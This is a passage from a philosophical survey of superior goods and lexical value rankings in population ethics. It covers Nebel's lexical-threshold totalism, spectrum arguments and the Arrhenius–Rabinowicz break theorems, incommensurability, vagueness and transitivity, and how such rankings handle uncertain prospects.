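One can also keep real numbers and claim that the total value of the lower good really does level off. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a deliberately artificial example in which one higher object has a value of 5, one lower object has a value of 2, and each further object of the same type adds half as much as the one before. The lower objects are then worth 2 + 1 + 1/2 + …, which is always less than 4, so a single higher object is better than any number of them.

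This view gives up additivity, and usually separability as well. Suppose that the contributions of the two types simply add together. One higher object, at 5, is better than two lower ones, at 3. But now suppose that the world already contains a higher object. A second one would add only 2.5, and two lower objects would still add 3, so the two lower objects are now the better addition. Which of them we should prefer depends on what else exists. (If every higher object kept adding 5, the order would be the same as in the lexical ranking with whole units, and it would be separable again.)

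Giving up additivity is not unusual. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and *The Significance of Value Additivity* illustrates the idea with a football team whose mediocre players coordinate so well that they beat a team of brilliant individuals. But creatures on distant planets don't affect one another the way teammates do. Nebel makes a similar point about a single life. A person may tire of a pleasure or remember having had it before, but we can imagine an oyster-like creature that does neither and whose life has two identical halves. It is hard to believe that the second half would be worth less to the creature.

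A ceiling also has the advantage of allowing a higher good to be weakly superior without being strongly superior, as with friendship and sweets, whereas pairs ranked lexically always give strong superiority.

### Totals of welfare with two components

Nebel uses his pairs (*i*, *t*), which give the important and trivial components of each life's welfare, to defend totalism, the view that one population is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare. He adds each component separately across a population and ranks the totals lexically, comparing *i* first. A life barely worth living has *i* = 0 and a positive *t*, while an excellent life has a positive *i*. Any number of lives barely worth living therefore has a total *i* of zero, so any population of excellent lives is better, and totalism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

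But the problem can return within the important component. Ten billion lives with *i* = 100 have a total of one trillion. If *i* can be as small as 0.001, ten quadrillion lives with that amount have a total of ten trillion, and so are better than the ten billion excellent lives. Nebel replies that the important good might not come in such small amounts. It may be something a life either has or lacks, or it may require a combination of goods, such as friendship, understanding and accomplishment, so that any life with a positive *i* is already rather good. This reply depends on a theory of what makes a life good, and a hedonist who thinks that no pleasure has lexical priority over another can't use it.

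Nebel also rejects the standard lexical ranking, because it implies that one excellent life is better than any number of lives barely worth living. He would prefer weak superiority, but a proof by Klint Jensen makes this difficult. Suppose that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but that one excellent life is not better than a million drab ones. If every two populations are comparable, then a million drab lives are at least as good as one excellent life. By separability, this comparison still holds if we add the same lives to both sides. Adding a million drab lives shows that two million drab lives are at least as good as one excellent life plus a million drab ones. Adding an excellent life instead shows that one excellent life plus a million drab ones is at least as good as two excellent lives. So two million drab lives are at least as good as two excellent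 ones. Repeating the argument shows that ten quadrillion drab lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the first assumption.

So anyone who accepts separability and weak superiority has to accept strong superiority too, or else deny that all populations are comparable. (Denying that "at least as good as" is transitive would also block the proof, but Nebel won't consider this.) He gives up comparability. On his *lexical-threshold view*, a large enough advantage in the important component outweighs any loss in the trivial one, while a smaller advantage outweighs only limited losses. If the threshold is Δ, and δ is the largest trivial loss that an important gain of exactly Δ can outweigh, then one total is at least as great as another if and only if it meets one of these conditions:

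- Its important component is greater by more than Δ.
- Its important component is at least as great, and so is its trivial component.
- Its important component is at least as great, its trivial component is smaller, and the ratio of the important gain to the trivial loss is greater than Δ/δ.

For example, let Δ be 10 and δ be 100, so the ratio has to be greater than 0.1. Then (11, 0) is better than (0, *t*) for any *t*. The total (5, 0) is better than (0, 20), because 5/20 is 0.25, but it is neither better nor worse than (0, 1,000), and the two aren't equally good either.

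Nebel illustrates the difference by imagining a friend who will die in a few days unless you connect her to a machine that gives her mild pleasure for a very long time. He thinks it might be permissible to connect her, but that it would be wrong if the alternative were several decades of good life in the real world. The view still has a drawback, because it implies that no number of drab lives is *better* than a single excellent life. Nebel now has serious doubts about whether values can be incomparable in this way. Without incomparability, his version of totalism would again imply either the Repugnant Conclusion or strong superiority.

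The views differ as follows:

| View | Additive? | Separable? | Real-number values? | Superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical ranking with pairs or infinitesimals | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| The same ranking with whole units, as *h* + *l*/(*l* + 1) | No | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Lower good with a ceiling | No | Not in general | Yes | Weak or strong |
| Nebel's lexical-threshold view | Yes | Yes | No | Weak, with some outcomes incomparable |

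### Does a higher good need infinite value?

If each unit of a lower good adds the same positive amount *x*, then *n* units add *nx*, which exceeds any given real number when *n* is large enough. It seems to follow that a good better than any number of these units can't have a finite value. Riley accepts this reasoning. He thinks that either a higher pleasure is worth some finite amount of lower pleasure, such as ten units, or the difference between them is infinite, and he chooses the second.

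Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the argument overlooks a third possibility because it assumes that value is additive. In their example, the higher object has a value of 5, yet it is better than any number of the lower ones.

They also think infinite value would be a bad way to understand superiority. If one act of virtue had infinite value, two acts would have the same infinite value, and it is hard to see how the second could make things better. A lexical ranking avoids this problem because it ranks two acts of virtue, (2, 0), above one, (1, 0). Nebel, following Rabinowicz, adds that a small chance of an infinite good would have the same expected value as a large chance of it.

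These objections apply to the ordinary symbol ∞, for which ∞ + ∞ = ∞, but not to the infinite numbers in Rizza's system, where 2*c* is greater than *c*. If we multiply *h* + *εl* by *c*, we get *ch* + *l*. The higher good's value changes from finite to infinite and the lower good's from infinitesimal to finite, but the ranking stays the same. Choosing between the two scales is like choosing between metres and centimetres. Someone who accepts a lexical ranking can therefore agree that the higher good is infinitely more valuable than the lower, if this means only what she already believes, that no number of lower goods could match it.

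It is also easy to read too much into finite numbers. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right that real numbers can represent strong superiority, even when the ranking is separable, if there aren't too many levels of value. But listing outcomes and giving them weights represents every ranking of this kind with numbers between 0 and 1, however great the differences in value. Because these numbers record only the order of outcomes, they can't be used to show that a higher good is only moderately better than a lower one. The example with a ceiling is a better answer to Riley because its numbers are supposed to measure how much value there is, but using it requires believing that the value of the lower good really does level off.

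The form of additivity that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject holds that the value of a whole made of two objects with no parts in common is the sum of their values. They also give a version for scales without a natural zero, in which an object adds the same amount of value to any whole it joins. If values are real numbers, either version implies that *n* lower goods, each adding value *x*, add up to *nx*, so the higher good can't have a finite value.

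This is consistent with Carlson's result, because he keeps addition and gives up the real numbers. A theory can have any two of superior goods, additive values and real-number values, but not all three. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz need to give up more than additivity only because they want to allow a series of gradually worse goods in which the first is strongly superior to the last but none is strongly superior to the next. They prove that no separable ranking allows such a series, and Carlson's values don't allow one either, because any additive ranking is separable.

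## Must such a ranking break somewhere between two almost identical goods?

A series of gradually worse goods is also the basis of the best-known argument against superiority. Compared with an hour of ecstatic pleasure, a slightly less intense pleasure that lasts twice as long seems better, and one that is slightly less intense again and twice as long again seems better still. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, describes a series like this that ends with an extremely long but barely noticeable pleasure. If each pleasure is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the barely noticeable pleasure is better than the ecstatic one. The same reasoning applies however long the ecstatic pleasure lasts, so ecstasy seems not to be even weakly superior to faint pleasure.

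Philosophers call this a sequence argument, a spectrum argument or a continuum argument. It works equally well for populations if we replace intensity with the quality of lives and duration with their number, and it then leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. It differs from the direct comparison between Haydn and the oyster because at each step we compare only two very similar things. However, if each step reduces the intensity by one per cent and doubles the duration, it takes 688 steps to reach a thousandth of the original intensity, and the pleasure then lasts about 10²⁰⁷ hours. The later steps compare durations that no one can imagine, although it is still easy to understand that one is twice the other.

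### A short proof

We can also state the problem without judging any particular step. In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that if the first good in a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the sequence is weakly superior to its immediate successor. They assume that "at least as good as" is transitive (if it holds between a first thing and a second, and between the second and a third, it also holds between the first and the third) and complete (of any two things, at least one is at least as good as the other).

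Suppose that A, B and C are three goods and that A is weakly superior to C. Then for some number *m*, *m* units of A are better than any number of units of C. If A is not weakly superior to B, there is some number *n* such that *m* units of A aren't better than *n* units of B. By completeness, these *n* units of B are at least as good as the *m* units of A, so by transitivity they are better than any number of units of C. B is then weakly superior to C. So at least one of the two steps, from A to B or from B to C, must involve weak superiority.

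For a longer sequence, we apply this reasoning to the first good, its successor and the last good. If the first is weakly superior to its successor, we have found the break. If not, the successor is weakly superior to the last good, so we drop the first good and repeat the step. We must find a break by the time only two goods remain.

This proof doesn't assume that value is additive, that the ranking is separable or that we can measure value with numbers. It also works however small the steps are. If enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones, and we can get from excellent lives to barely good ones by changes too small to notice, then at some point enough lives of one sort are better than any number of lives almost exactly like them.

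### Weak breaks without strong ones

Ryberg thought that the break would have to be more drastic. He argued in 2002 that if the first good is strongly superior to the last, then some good must be strongly superior to its neighbour, and he concluded that there are no superior goods, because two nearly identical goods can't differ that much. But a sequence can have strong superiority between its ends without having it between any neighbours. Suppose that the values of *k* units of three goods are as follows:

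| Units (*k*) | A: 6 − 2/*k* | B: 5 − 3/*k* | C: 3.9 − 2.9/*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 5.98 | 4.97 | 3.87 |
| Ceiling, never reached | 6 | 5 | 3.9 |

One unit of A is worth 4, so it is better than any amount of C. But it isn't better than any amount of B, since four units of B are worth 4.25. One unit of B isn't better than any amount of C either, because it is worth 2 and two units of C are worth 2.45. So A is strongly superior to C, but A isn't strongly superior to B, nor B to C. As the theorem requires, A is still weakly superior to B, and B to C, because two units of A are better than any amount of B, and three units of B are better than any amount of C.

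Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that we can construct such a sequence whenever one good is better than another and is weakly but not strongly superior to it. Suppose again that enough hot baths would be better than an afternoon of friendship, but that no number of baths would be better than a lifetime of friendship. The sequence starts with 20,000 afternoons of friendship, loses one afternoon at each step until a single afternoon is left, and ends with a bath. The 20,000 afternoons are better than any number of baths. But no item in the sequence is better than every number of the item after it, because three bundles that are one afternoon shorter contain more afternoons in total than the longer bundle, and enough baths would be better than the last afternoon.

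A ranking that is separable, transitive and complete cannot avoid a strong break in this way. In the table, three units of B are exactly as good as one unit of A, and two units of C are better than one unit of B. If the ranking were separable, we could replace each unit of B with two units of C without making things worse, so six units of C would be at least as good as one unit of A. But six units of C are worth only about 3.42, which is less than one unit of A. So at least one replacement must have made the whole worse, even though what we put in was better than what we took out. The same chain of replacements works for a sequence of any length, so a ranking that meets all three conditions must make some good strongly superior to its neighbour.

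### Accepting the break

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz couldn't agree on what their theorem shows, and in 2005 they left the reader to decide. We might conclude that small worsenings never lead to a radical difference in value, so apparent superiorities disappear once we notice the steps connecting the two goods, or that one good can be weakly superior to another while being only slightly better. In their later chapter, they suggest that the answer may depend on the goods. They say we may find it counterintuitive that enough pleasures of one intensity are better than any number of slightly less intense ones. But if a good life includes achievements and other kinds of excellence, we may have no problem accepting that a series of small worsenings leads to something strongly inferior.

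A weak break is easier to accept than it sounds if the value of every good has a ceiling. Suppose a good with ceiling *c* is worth *c*/2 for one unit and *c* − *c*/(2*k*) for *k* units. Let the first good in a sequence have a ceiling of 100, the next 99.9, the next 99.8, and so on. One unit of the first good is worth 50, and one unit of the second is worth 49.95. For any equal number of units, their values differ by less than 0.1. But 500 units of the first are worth 99.9, which no amount of the second can reach, so the first good is weakly superior. After 500 steps the ceiling has dropped to 50, and one unit of the first good is better than any amount of the last. Each good in this sequence is weakly superior to the next just because its ceiling is slightly higher, which doesn't seem like a radical difference.

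*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) illustrates the same formal result with examples about suffering. Vinding aims to show that extreme suffering could be lexically worse than milder bads without any great difference between neighbours in the series connecting them. The title is accurate if an "abrupt break" means strong superiority between neighbours, but weak superiority between some neighbours remains unless we give up transitivity or completeness.

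A ceiling on the value of additional lives usually conflicts with separability. Many defenders of lexical views want to keep separability, and then they can't have a merely weak break. According to Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, if the ranking is also complete, a series of lives that each contain one more second of pain than the last may include a life that is better than *any* number of lives with one additional second of pain. If it is wrong to choose the worse of two options, it would then be wrong to create a trillion lives with the extra second of pain when we could create one without it. This is much harder to accept than a small difference between two ceilings.

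### Denying that the steps are small

Defenders of a strong break can reply that a small change in what happens can make a large difference to value. For example, one word can determine whether someone has made a promise. Thornley therefore defines small steps by what happens in a life rather than by how good the life is. Two neighbouring lives might differ by one second spent in pain, believing something false, listening to beautiful music or talking with a loved one. It's hard to deny that enough such changes could turn any life into any other.

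But it doesn't follow that each change makes the life only *slightly* worse. If an excellent life contains some of a higher good and a barely good life contains none, some step must reduce the amount of that good to zero. At that step, the life might stop being meaningful or autonomous, as Nebel suggests, or lose the combination of goods in Griffin's fifty years. A defender of the ranking can claim that this loss is great, however small the physical change that causes it.

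Vinding (2020) argues in *Clarifying lexical thresholds* that lexical views are better stated in terms of what an experience is like than the stimulus that causes it. He is responding to critics who sometimes claim that a lexical view must say extreme suffering begins when a hot object reaches some precise temperature. His reply answers the complaint about temperature, but a critic can construct another series in which the experiences themselves differ very little.

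Thornley thinks that calling the difference in value large only hides the problem, because we still have to believe that a difference of one second of pain, or of conversation with a friend, could make one life better than any number of others. How serious this is depends on the higher good. If a person either has autonomy or lacks it, it isn't absurd that some small event finally takes it away. But friendship and understanding seem to come in degrees, and it's very hard to believe that any particular second of friendship matters this much. The reply also doesn't help with a series that changes the *probability* of a loss by small amounts instead of the loss itself, as Thornley shows in a separate theorem about prospects.

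### Incomparable neighbours

Parfit thought we should give up completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Parfit's term for a similar relation was "imprecisely equal".

Thornley makes the idea plausible with an example. Suppose that ten people could each live for 20 years in ecstasy or for 80 years in comfort, and that neither outcome seems better. If the two were equally good, anything better than the 80 comfortable years would also be better than the 20 ecstatic ones. Eighty-one years of comfort are better than 80, but they don't seem better than the 20 years of ecstasy. So the original outcomes aren't equally good, and we have to call them incommensurable.

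If we drop completeness, we can deny that every population in the sequence is better than the one before it without claiming that any is worse, because some may be incommensurable with their predecessors. The earlier proof no longer works, since it relies on the step from "x is not better than y" to "y is at least as good as x", which requires completeness. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a weaker theorem that needs only transitivity. Some good in the sequence has an amount that no amount of the next good is *better* than. Otherwise, every amount of each good would be worse than some amount of the next. By transitivity, every amount of the first good would then be worse than some amount of the last, so the first good couldn't be weakly superior to the last.

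So we can keep weak superiority between the ends of the sequence while accepting only this milder relation between neighbours. Nebel's lexical-threshold view does this by making two populations incommensurable when one has a small advantage in the important component of welfare and the other has enough additional trivial goods.

Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, show that incommensurability must be radical to block the argument. If two populations are the same size but the lives in one are slightly worse, that population is worse. Adding more of the slightly worse lives can make it incommensurable with the other population, but never better. Given separability, no number of the slightly worse lives can be better than even a single life of the better sort.

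Ordinary cases of incommensurability don't seem to be like this. Thornley compares two jobs with the same salary, one of which is worse because it requires an extra minute of work each week. A small pay rise for the worse job might make the two incommensurable, but a large enough rise would surely make that job better. If pay can make up for a minute of work, it's strange that a trillion good lives can't make up for a second of pain.

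Rabinowicz has since argued that radical incommensurability may be acceptable if we understand value in terms of which preferences are fitting. Two populations can then be incommensurable because it is permissible to prefer either one. One person might permissibly give quality absolute priority over quantity while another permissibly does not, and their disagreement needn't disappear as the numbers grow. But this explanation works only if it is reasonable to give absolute priority to a tiny difference in quality, which critics of the sequence's break will doubt.

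Incommensurability by itself also doesn't explain why we thought each population was better than the last. If two populations are incommensurable, neither is better, so we might just as easily have thought each was worse than the last. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) answer that some populations in the sequence are only *almost* better than their predecessors. "Almost better" isn't transitive even though "better" is, so a long series of almost-better steps can end with a population that isn't better than the first at all.

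### Vagueness

Other philosophers compare the sequence argument to the sorites paradox. In a line of 1,000 people, the first is 2.5 metres tall and each of the others is a millimetre shorter than the person before. If being a millimetre shorter can never make the difference between tall and not tall, then the last person, at about 1.5 metres, must be tall too. Nobody accepts this conclusion, and most people would say the argument fails because "tall" is vague. Perhaps "better than" is vague in the same way.

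Parfit and Stuart Rachels objected that the two arguments have different structures. In the sorites paradox each step supposedly makes no difference, whereas in the sequence argument each step supposedly makes things better. Thomas replies by inventing a relation. One pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more pleasure in total. If we reduce an ecstatic pleasure's intensity very slightly and double its length, the new pleasure seems to outdo the old one, since such a small drop surely can't take us from ecstatic to not ecstatic. But repeating this step eventually produces a barely noticeable pleasure, which can't outdo an ecstatic one, however long it lasts, because it is never ecstatic. Each step supposedly makes a difference, as in the sequence argument, but the paradox comes entirely from the vagueness of "ecstatic".

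Thomas also finds an ordinary sorites inside the original argument. Call an intensity "super" if, for any pleasure at the original ecstatic intensity, some pleasure at this intensity is better. An intensity one step below ecstasy seems to be super. If any intensity is super, the next one down seems to be super too, since more duration can always make up for a small loss of intensity. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that barely noticeable pleasure is super. This argument has the same form as the argument about height, so whatever answers that argument should be relevant here.

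According to supervaluationism, a common theory of vagueness, there are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Each way draws a boundary for "ecstatic", but in a different place. So the claim that a given pleasure is better than the previous one is true on nearly all of them. This could explain why each claim is so convincing even though they can't all be true. Thomas thinks the same could be true of "better than". Vagueness is also compatible with incommensurability, and could explain why we are inclined to think the longer of two neighbouring pleasures is better when they are incommensurable.

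Larry Temkin objects that the sequence moves in the wrong direction. People in the line get steadily shorter until they are no longer tall, but the pleasures get steadily better until they are suddenly no better than the first. Thomas answers that on the vagueness view it isn't determinate that each pleasure is better than the one before. As the sequence goes on, a pleasure is better than the original ecstatic one on a smaller and smaller share of the acceptable meanings of "better."

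Handfield and Rabinowicz raise a more serious worry, that vagueness doesn't remove the break. If the ranking is complete and separable on every acceptable way of making it precise, then on each of them some life is strongly superior to a slightly worse one. Vagueness only means that there's no fact about which life it is. Thomas can reply that supervaluationists already accept that some person in the line is tall while the next person isn't, and that this sounds just as bad until we add that no particular person is the last tall one. But whether we call someone tall matters very little when the next person is a millimetre shorter, whereas a strong break implies that one life is better than any number of slightly worse ones. Vagueness explains well why we can't find the break and why each step looks right, but it doesn't make the difference across the break any smaller.

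### Giving up transitivity

Rachels and Temkin accept both that each pleasure is better than the one before it and that the first is better than the last. They conclude that "better than" is not transitive, and that a series of outcomes can form a circle in which each is better than the one before it.

Denying transitivity keeps every intuition about the sequence, and the theorem of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz no longer applies. But if someone could choose any of the pleasures in the circle, each would be worse than some other, so a rule against choosing something when a better alternative is available would forbid them all. Broome thinks that transitivity belongs to the logic of comparatives, so that denying it for "better than" would be like denying it for "taller than". Denying transitivity would also be an odd way to defend a lexical ranking, because rankings by pairs of numbers, like rankings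 by single numbers, are always transitive.

Temkin's case rests partly on the idea that the value of an outcome can depend on the alternatives. For instance, duration might matter most when we compare two similar pleasures, but intensity when we compare ecstasy with something barely noticeable. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield argues that this idea gives very limited support to intransitivity because, on its most plausible interpretations, it is necessary but not sufficient for transitivity to fail. Even if the values of two pleasures change when a third becomes available, the three might still have a transitive order when all of them are available.

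Giving up transitivity also doesn't settle which pleasure to choose. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several possible answers to which option in the series is best, and that none of them depends on accepting or rejecting transitivity. If this is right, the series gives us less reason to reject transitivity than it first seems to.

### A similar dilemma without superior goods

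If we accept the Repugnant Conclusion, no good life needs to be superior to another, because on an Archimedean view of populations, enough lives that each make the world slightly better can be better than any population of excellent lives. Thornley argues that the problem remains, because Archimedean views still have to rank good lives above bad ones.

Suppose adding a certain good life makes some population better, and adding a certain bad life makes some population worse. If the ranking is separable, each life has the same effect on every population, including an empty one. Any number of the good lives is therefore better than an empty population, and any number of the bad lives is worse. By transitivity, a single good life is better than any number of the bad ones.

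We can start with a long and turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries, and add one second of pain at a time until the life is bad. If any number of lives at each stage were worse than some number at the next, then some number of the bad lives would be better than the good ones, which we have just ruled out. So at some stage, some number of lives must be not worse than any number of lives with one more second of pain. Separability strengthens this, as it did for lexical views, so that even one life at that stage is not worse than any number at the next.

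If the ranking is complete, we can strengthen "not worse" to "better", and one second of pain makes the difference between a good life and one that is neutral or bad. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, makes the same point with two hangnails' worth of pain. This sharp boundary is hard to believe if we doubt that there are exact facts about how much joy makes up for a given amount of misery.

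The alternative is to say that some lives between good and bad are neutral, in the sense that adding one makes a population neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. This removes the sharp boundary but leads to a stranger result. Call an enormous population of wonderful lives Heaven and an enormous population of terrible lives Hell. On an Archimedean view, there is a number *n* such that *n* fairly good lives are better than Heaven and *n* fairly bad lives are worse than Hell.

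Thornley starts with *n* of the special neutral lives, which are incommensurable with nobody existing. He assumes that if we improve one of them very slightly and add enough neutral lives to the other side, the two sides will remain incommensurable, because incommensurability usually survives small changes, as in the example of 80 and 81 years of comfort. Repeating this step eventually shows that *n* fairly good lives are incommensurable with some large number of neutral ones. Making the lives worse instead shows that *n* fairly bad lives are also incommensurable with some large number of neutral ones. Thornley takes the larger of these two numbers. That many neutral lives can't be worse than Heaven, because they would then also be worse than the *n* good lives, which are better than Heaven. Likewise, they can't be better than Hell. In his thesis, Thornley calls such a population a Purgatory.

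Thornley concludes that the dilemma for lexical views gives us little reason to prefer an Archimedean view. His argument shows that we can't reject lexical views just because they put strong superiority between two nearly identical lives, since almost everyone who accepts separability must either do the same or accept radical incommensurability. This helps defenders of superior goods, because many versions of the sequence argument seem to rely on the idea that strong superiority can't hold between nearly identical goods.

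But the additional break is more troubling than the one between good and bad lives. If a good life makes the world very slightly better and its neighbour makes the world very slightly worse, it's not surprising that no number of the second could match one of the first. A profit of one penny is better than any number of one-penny losses. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering calls this kind of break both abrupt and gradual, since a state can be bad to only a tiny degree and still be lexically worse than a neutral one, and considers whether a threshold between mild and intense suffering could be similar. On a separable lexical view, however, the lives on both sides of the additional break make the world better, and the value they add never shrinks. No change of sign explains why a trillion lives just below the break couldn't match a single life that contains one second less of pain.

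The argument for a sharp boundary between good and bad lives assumes transitivity, separability and small steps, but not the Archimedean property, so it applies to separable lexical views too. These views therefore need that boundary, or incommensurability around it, and they also need a break or incommensurability somewhere among the good lives. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion needs only the first.

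## What happens to such a ranking when outcomes are uncertain?

The angel in Crisp's story offers a choice between Haydn's life and the oyster's life, each guaranteed if chosen. Real choices rarely offer such certainty. A donation or a new law only changes the chances of various outcomes, so a theory of superior goods needs to rank prospects as well as outcomes.

### Continuity

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, assigns each outcome a number called its utility and ranks one prospect above another if its expected utility is higher. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence, and *continuity*. Independence requires that if one prospect is better than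 another, it stays better when we mix both, in the same proportions, with a third. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

The most natural way to extend a lexical ranking to prospects is to average each number in the pair separately and compare the averages lexically. Let A be Haydn's life, (1, 0), B a million years as an oyster, (0, 1,000,000), and C one year as an oyster, (0, 1). A gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise has averages of (*p*, 1 − *p*). If *p* is above zero, the gamble's first number is higher than B's, so the gamble is better than B. This violates continuity, which requires at least one such gamble to be worse than B. On this ranking, a one-in-a-trillion chance of Haydn's life, with one year as an oyster otherwise, is better than a million years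 as an oyster for certain.

Continuity also fails when we could lose a higher good we already have. Let A be (1, 1), B be (1, 0) and C be (0, 0). Any gamble between A and C has an expected first number below 1, so it is worse than B, even if the chance of C is one in a trillion. But people who think that a human life outranks any amount of entertainment still drive to the cinema, which very slightly raises their chance of dying.

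A lexical ranking violates continuity but can still satisfy the other axioms. Unlike a theory that gives Haydn's life infinite value, it ranks a certainty of that life above a 1 per cent chance of it. So violating continuity is not obviously a mistake in itself, and the more serious worry is about the choices such a ranking would require.

### When every act changes the odds

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) imagines a donor choosing between an anti-poverty charity and an art school. The charity would greatly improve many lives that are barely worth living. The school might use the money to find and train someone who produces a masterpiece. Huemer is arguing against Parfit's view that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if the loss brings a great net benefit in lesser goods.

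Suppose the donation to the school has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a masterpiece, and the same donation to the charity would add a billion units of lower goods. The average amounts of higher and lower goods are (0.000000001, 0) for the school and (0, 1,000,000,000) for the charity, so a lexical ranking favours the school. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training and money. Huemer concludes that art could absorb all charitable donations before any went to improving barely good lives.

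Defenders could reply that fighting poverty also promotes higher goods. People who escape poverty may have more time for friendship and more control over their lives, and some may write symphonies. This could well make the charity the better choice. But on this view, the extra comfort, food and pleasure matter only as means to higher goods. Lower goods could decide a choice only if the options gave exactly the same expected amount of the higher good. This almost never happens, so a theory that ranks friendship above pleasure ends up giving pleasure almost no weight in practice.

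If we instead gave the higher good priority only when we were certain to gain or lose it, the priority would almost never apply, because, as Huemer points out, we are almost never certain of this.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A more popular answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists many philosophers who have discussed this as a way to apply absolute moral rules under risk. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the donor can ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of a masterpiece and help the poor.

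In 2006, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that a threshold can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair, because small risks add up. Their example, as Huemer reports it, involves killing a skier who is endangering several other people, when we aren't sure whether he is doing so intentionally. Suppose that it is absolutely wrong to kill him if he is innocent, meaning that he isn't doing it intentionally, and that this rule applies when the chance that he is innocent is above 5 per cent. Now suppose two such skiers are on different slopes, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. We may kill either one to save the people he threatens, whatever we do about the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or almost 8 per cent, so we may not kill both.

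Huemer gives a version for superior goods. You have $20,000 to give away, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to continue their work. Each has a 0.9 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece if you support them. Suppose that a chance of a masterpiece outranks any benefit to the poor only if it is above a threshold of 1 per cent. Each gift alone falls below the threshold, so the money would do more good for the poor. Together, the gifts have a 1 − 0.991² chance of producing at least one masterpiece, or about 1.8 per cent, so supporting both artists is better than any benefit to the poor. This implies that each gift is a mistake whatever you do with the other $10,000, but that you ought to make both.

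Huemer uses criminal trials to argue against the obvious response, which is to apply the threshold to whole sequences of acts. Suppose that we may never knowingly punish an innocent person, that the threshold is again 1 per cent, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of this, or one in 100,000. The chance that at least one convicted person is innocent is just under 1 per cent after 1,005 convictions, exceeds 1 per cent with the next, and reaches about 99.995 per cent after a million. The rule would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large country. If jurors had to count only the risks they had personally taken, the standard of proof would depend on which jurors had served before.

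We could also set the limit on the risk to any one person. Huemer compares two ways of ending a war. One has a 10.1 per cent chance of killing a single innocent man. The other destroys one of ten cities, chosen at random, and kills a million innocent people. A limit of 10 per cent rules out the first plan but not the second, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent.

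It might seem better to ignore small *differences* in probability instead. Suppose we ignore any difference below 1 percentage point in the chance of a higher good, and let pleasure decide in those cases. Consider three prospects:

| Prospect | Chance of the higher good | Units of pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50.0% | 0 |
| Y | 49.4% | 1 |
| Z | 48.8% | 2 |

Y is better than X, and Z is better than Y, because the differences in probability are too small to count. But X is better than Z, because the difference between them is 1.2 points, which is large enough to count. H. Orri Stefánsson raises a trilemma for lexical models of precaution, in which they lead to choice cycles like this one, to paralysis, or to giving extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value.

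Which outcomes fall below a probability threshold also depends on how finely we describe them. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. If we treat these as separate outcomes, we have to ignore all of them. The paper proposes a better version of the threshold rule, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of a prospect, except to break ties. But this version still implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

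### Putting a ceiling on the lower good

Another repair keeps the lexical ranking of certain outcomes and uses a different rule for prospects. If the higher good comes in whole units, we can adapt the formula *h* + *l*/(*l* + 1) and let the utility of an outcome be

*u*(*h*, *l*) = *h* + *cl*/(*l* + 1),

where *c*, a positive number no larger than 1, is the ceiling on what lower goods can add. If we rank prospects by expected utility, continuity holds, and a large enough gain in lower goods can make up for a small enough drop in the chance of a higher one. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, also use orthodox expected utility theory to defend the view that some considerations outweigh any number of lesser ones.

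If *c* is 1, the higher good keeps very little of its priority. An 80 per cent chance of one unit of it has an expected utility of 0.8, while nine units of pleasure for certain have a utility of 0.9. However likely the unit of the higher good is, if it is not certain, some guaranteed amount of pleasure is better than the chance of getting it.

A smaller *c* gives the higher good more protection. If *c* is 0.01, any amount of certain pleasure has a utility below 0.01, so a 2 per cent chance of the higher good is always better. But two units of pleasure have a utility of about 0.0067, so they are better than a 0.5 per cent chance. This works somewhat like a threshold, but avoids the paradox of the two artists. Suppose that $10,000 would give the poor 19 units of lower goods, that $20,000 would give them 38, and that there are no other lower goods in the world. The first $10,000 adds 0.0095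 to utility, which is more than the 0.009 from supporting an artist, but the second adds only about 0.0002. It is therefore best to support one artist and give the rest to the poor, and no rule condemns each gift separately while requiring both.

The world already contains many lower goods. If it contains a million units of pleasure, doubling them adds only about 0.000000005 to the utility. Increasing the chance of a single higher good by one in a hundred million would be better than that doubling. The objection that tiny chances decide everything therefore applies again in any world that already has plenty of pleasure. We could choose a function that rises more slowly, but the same problem would arise in a larger world.

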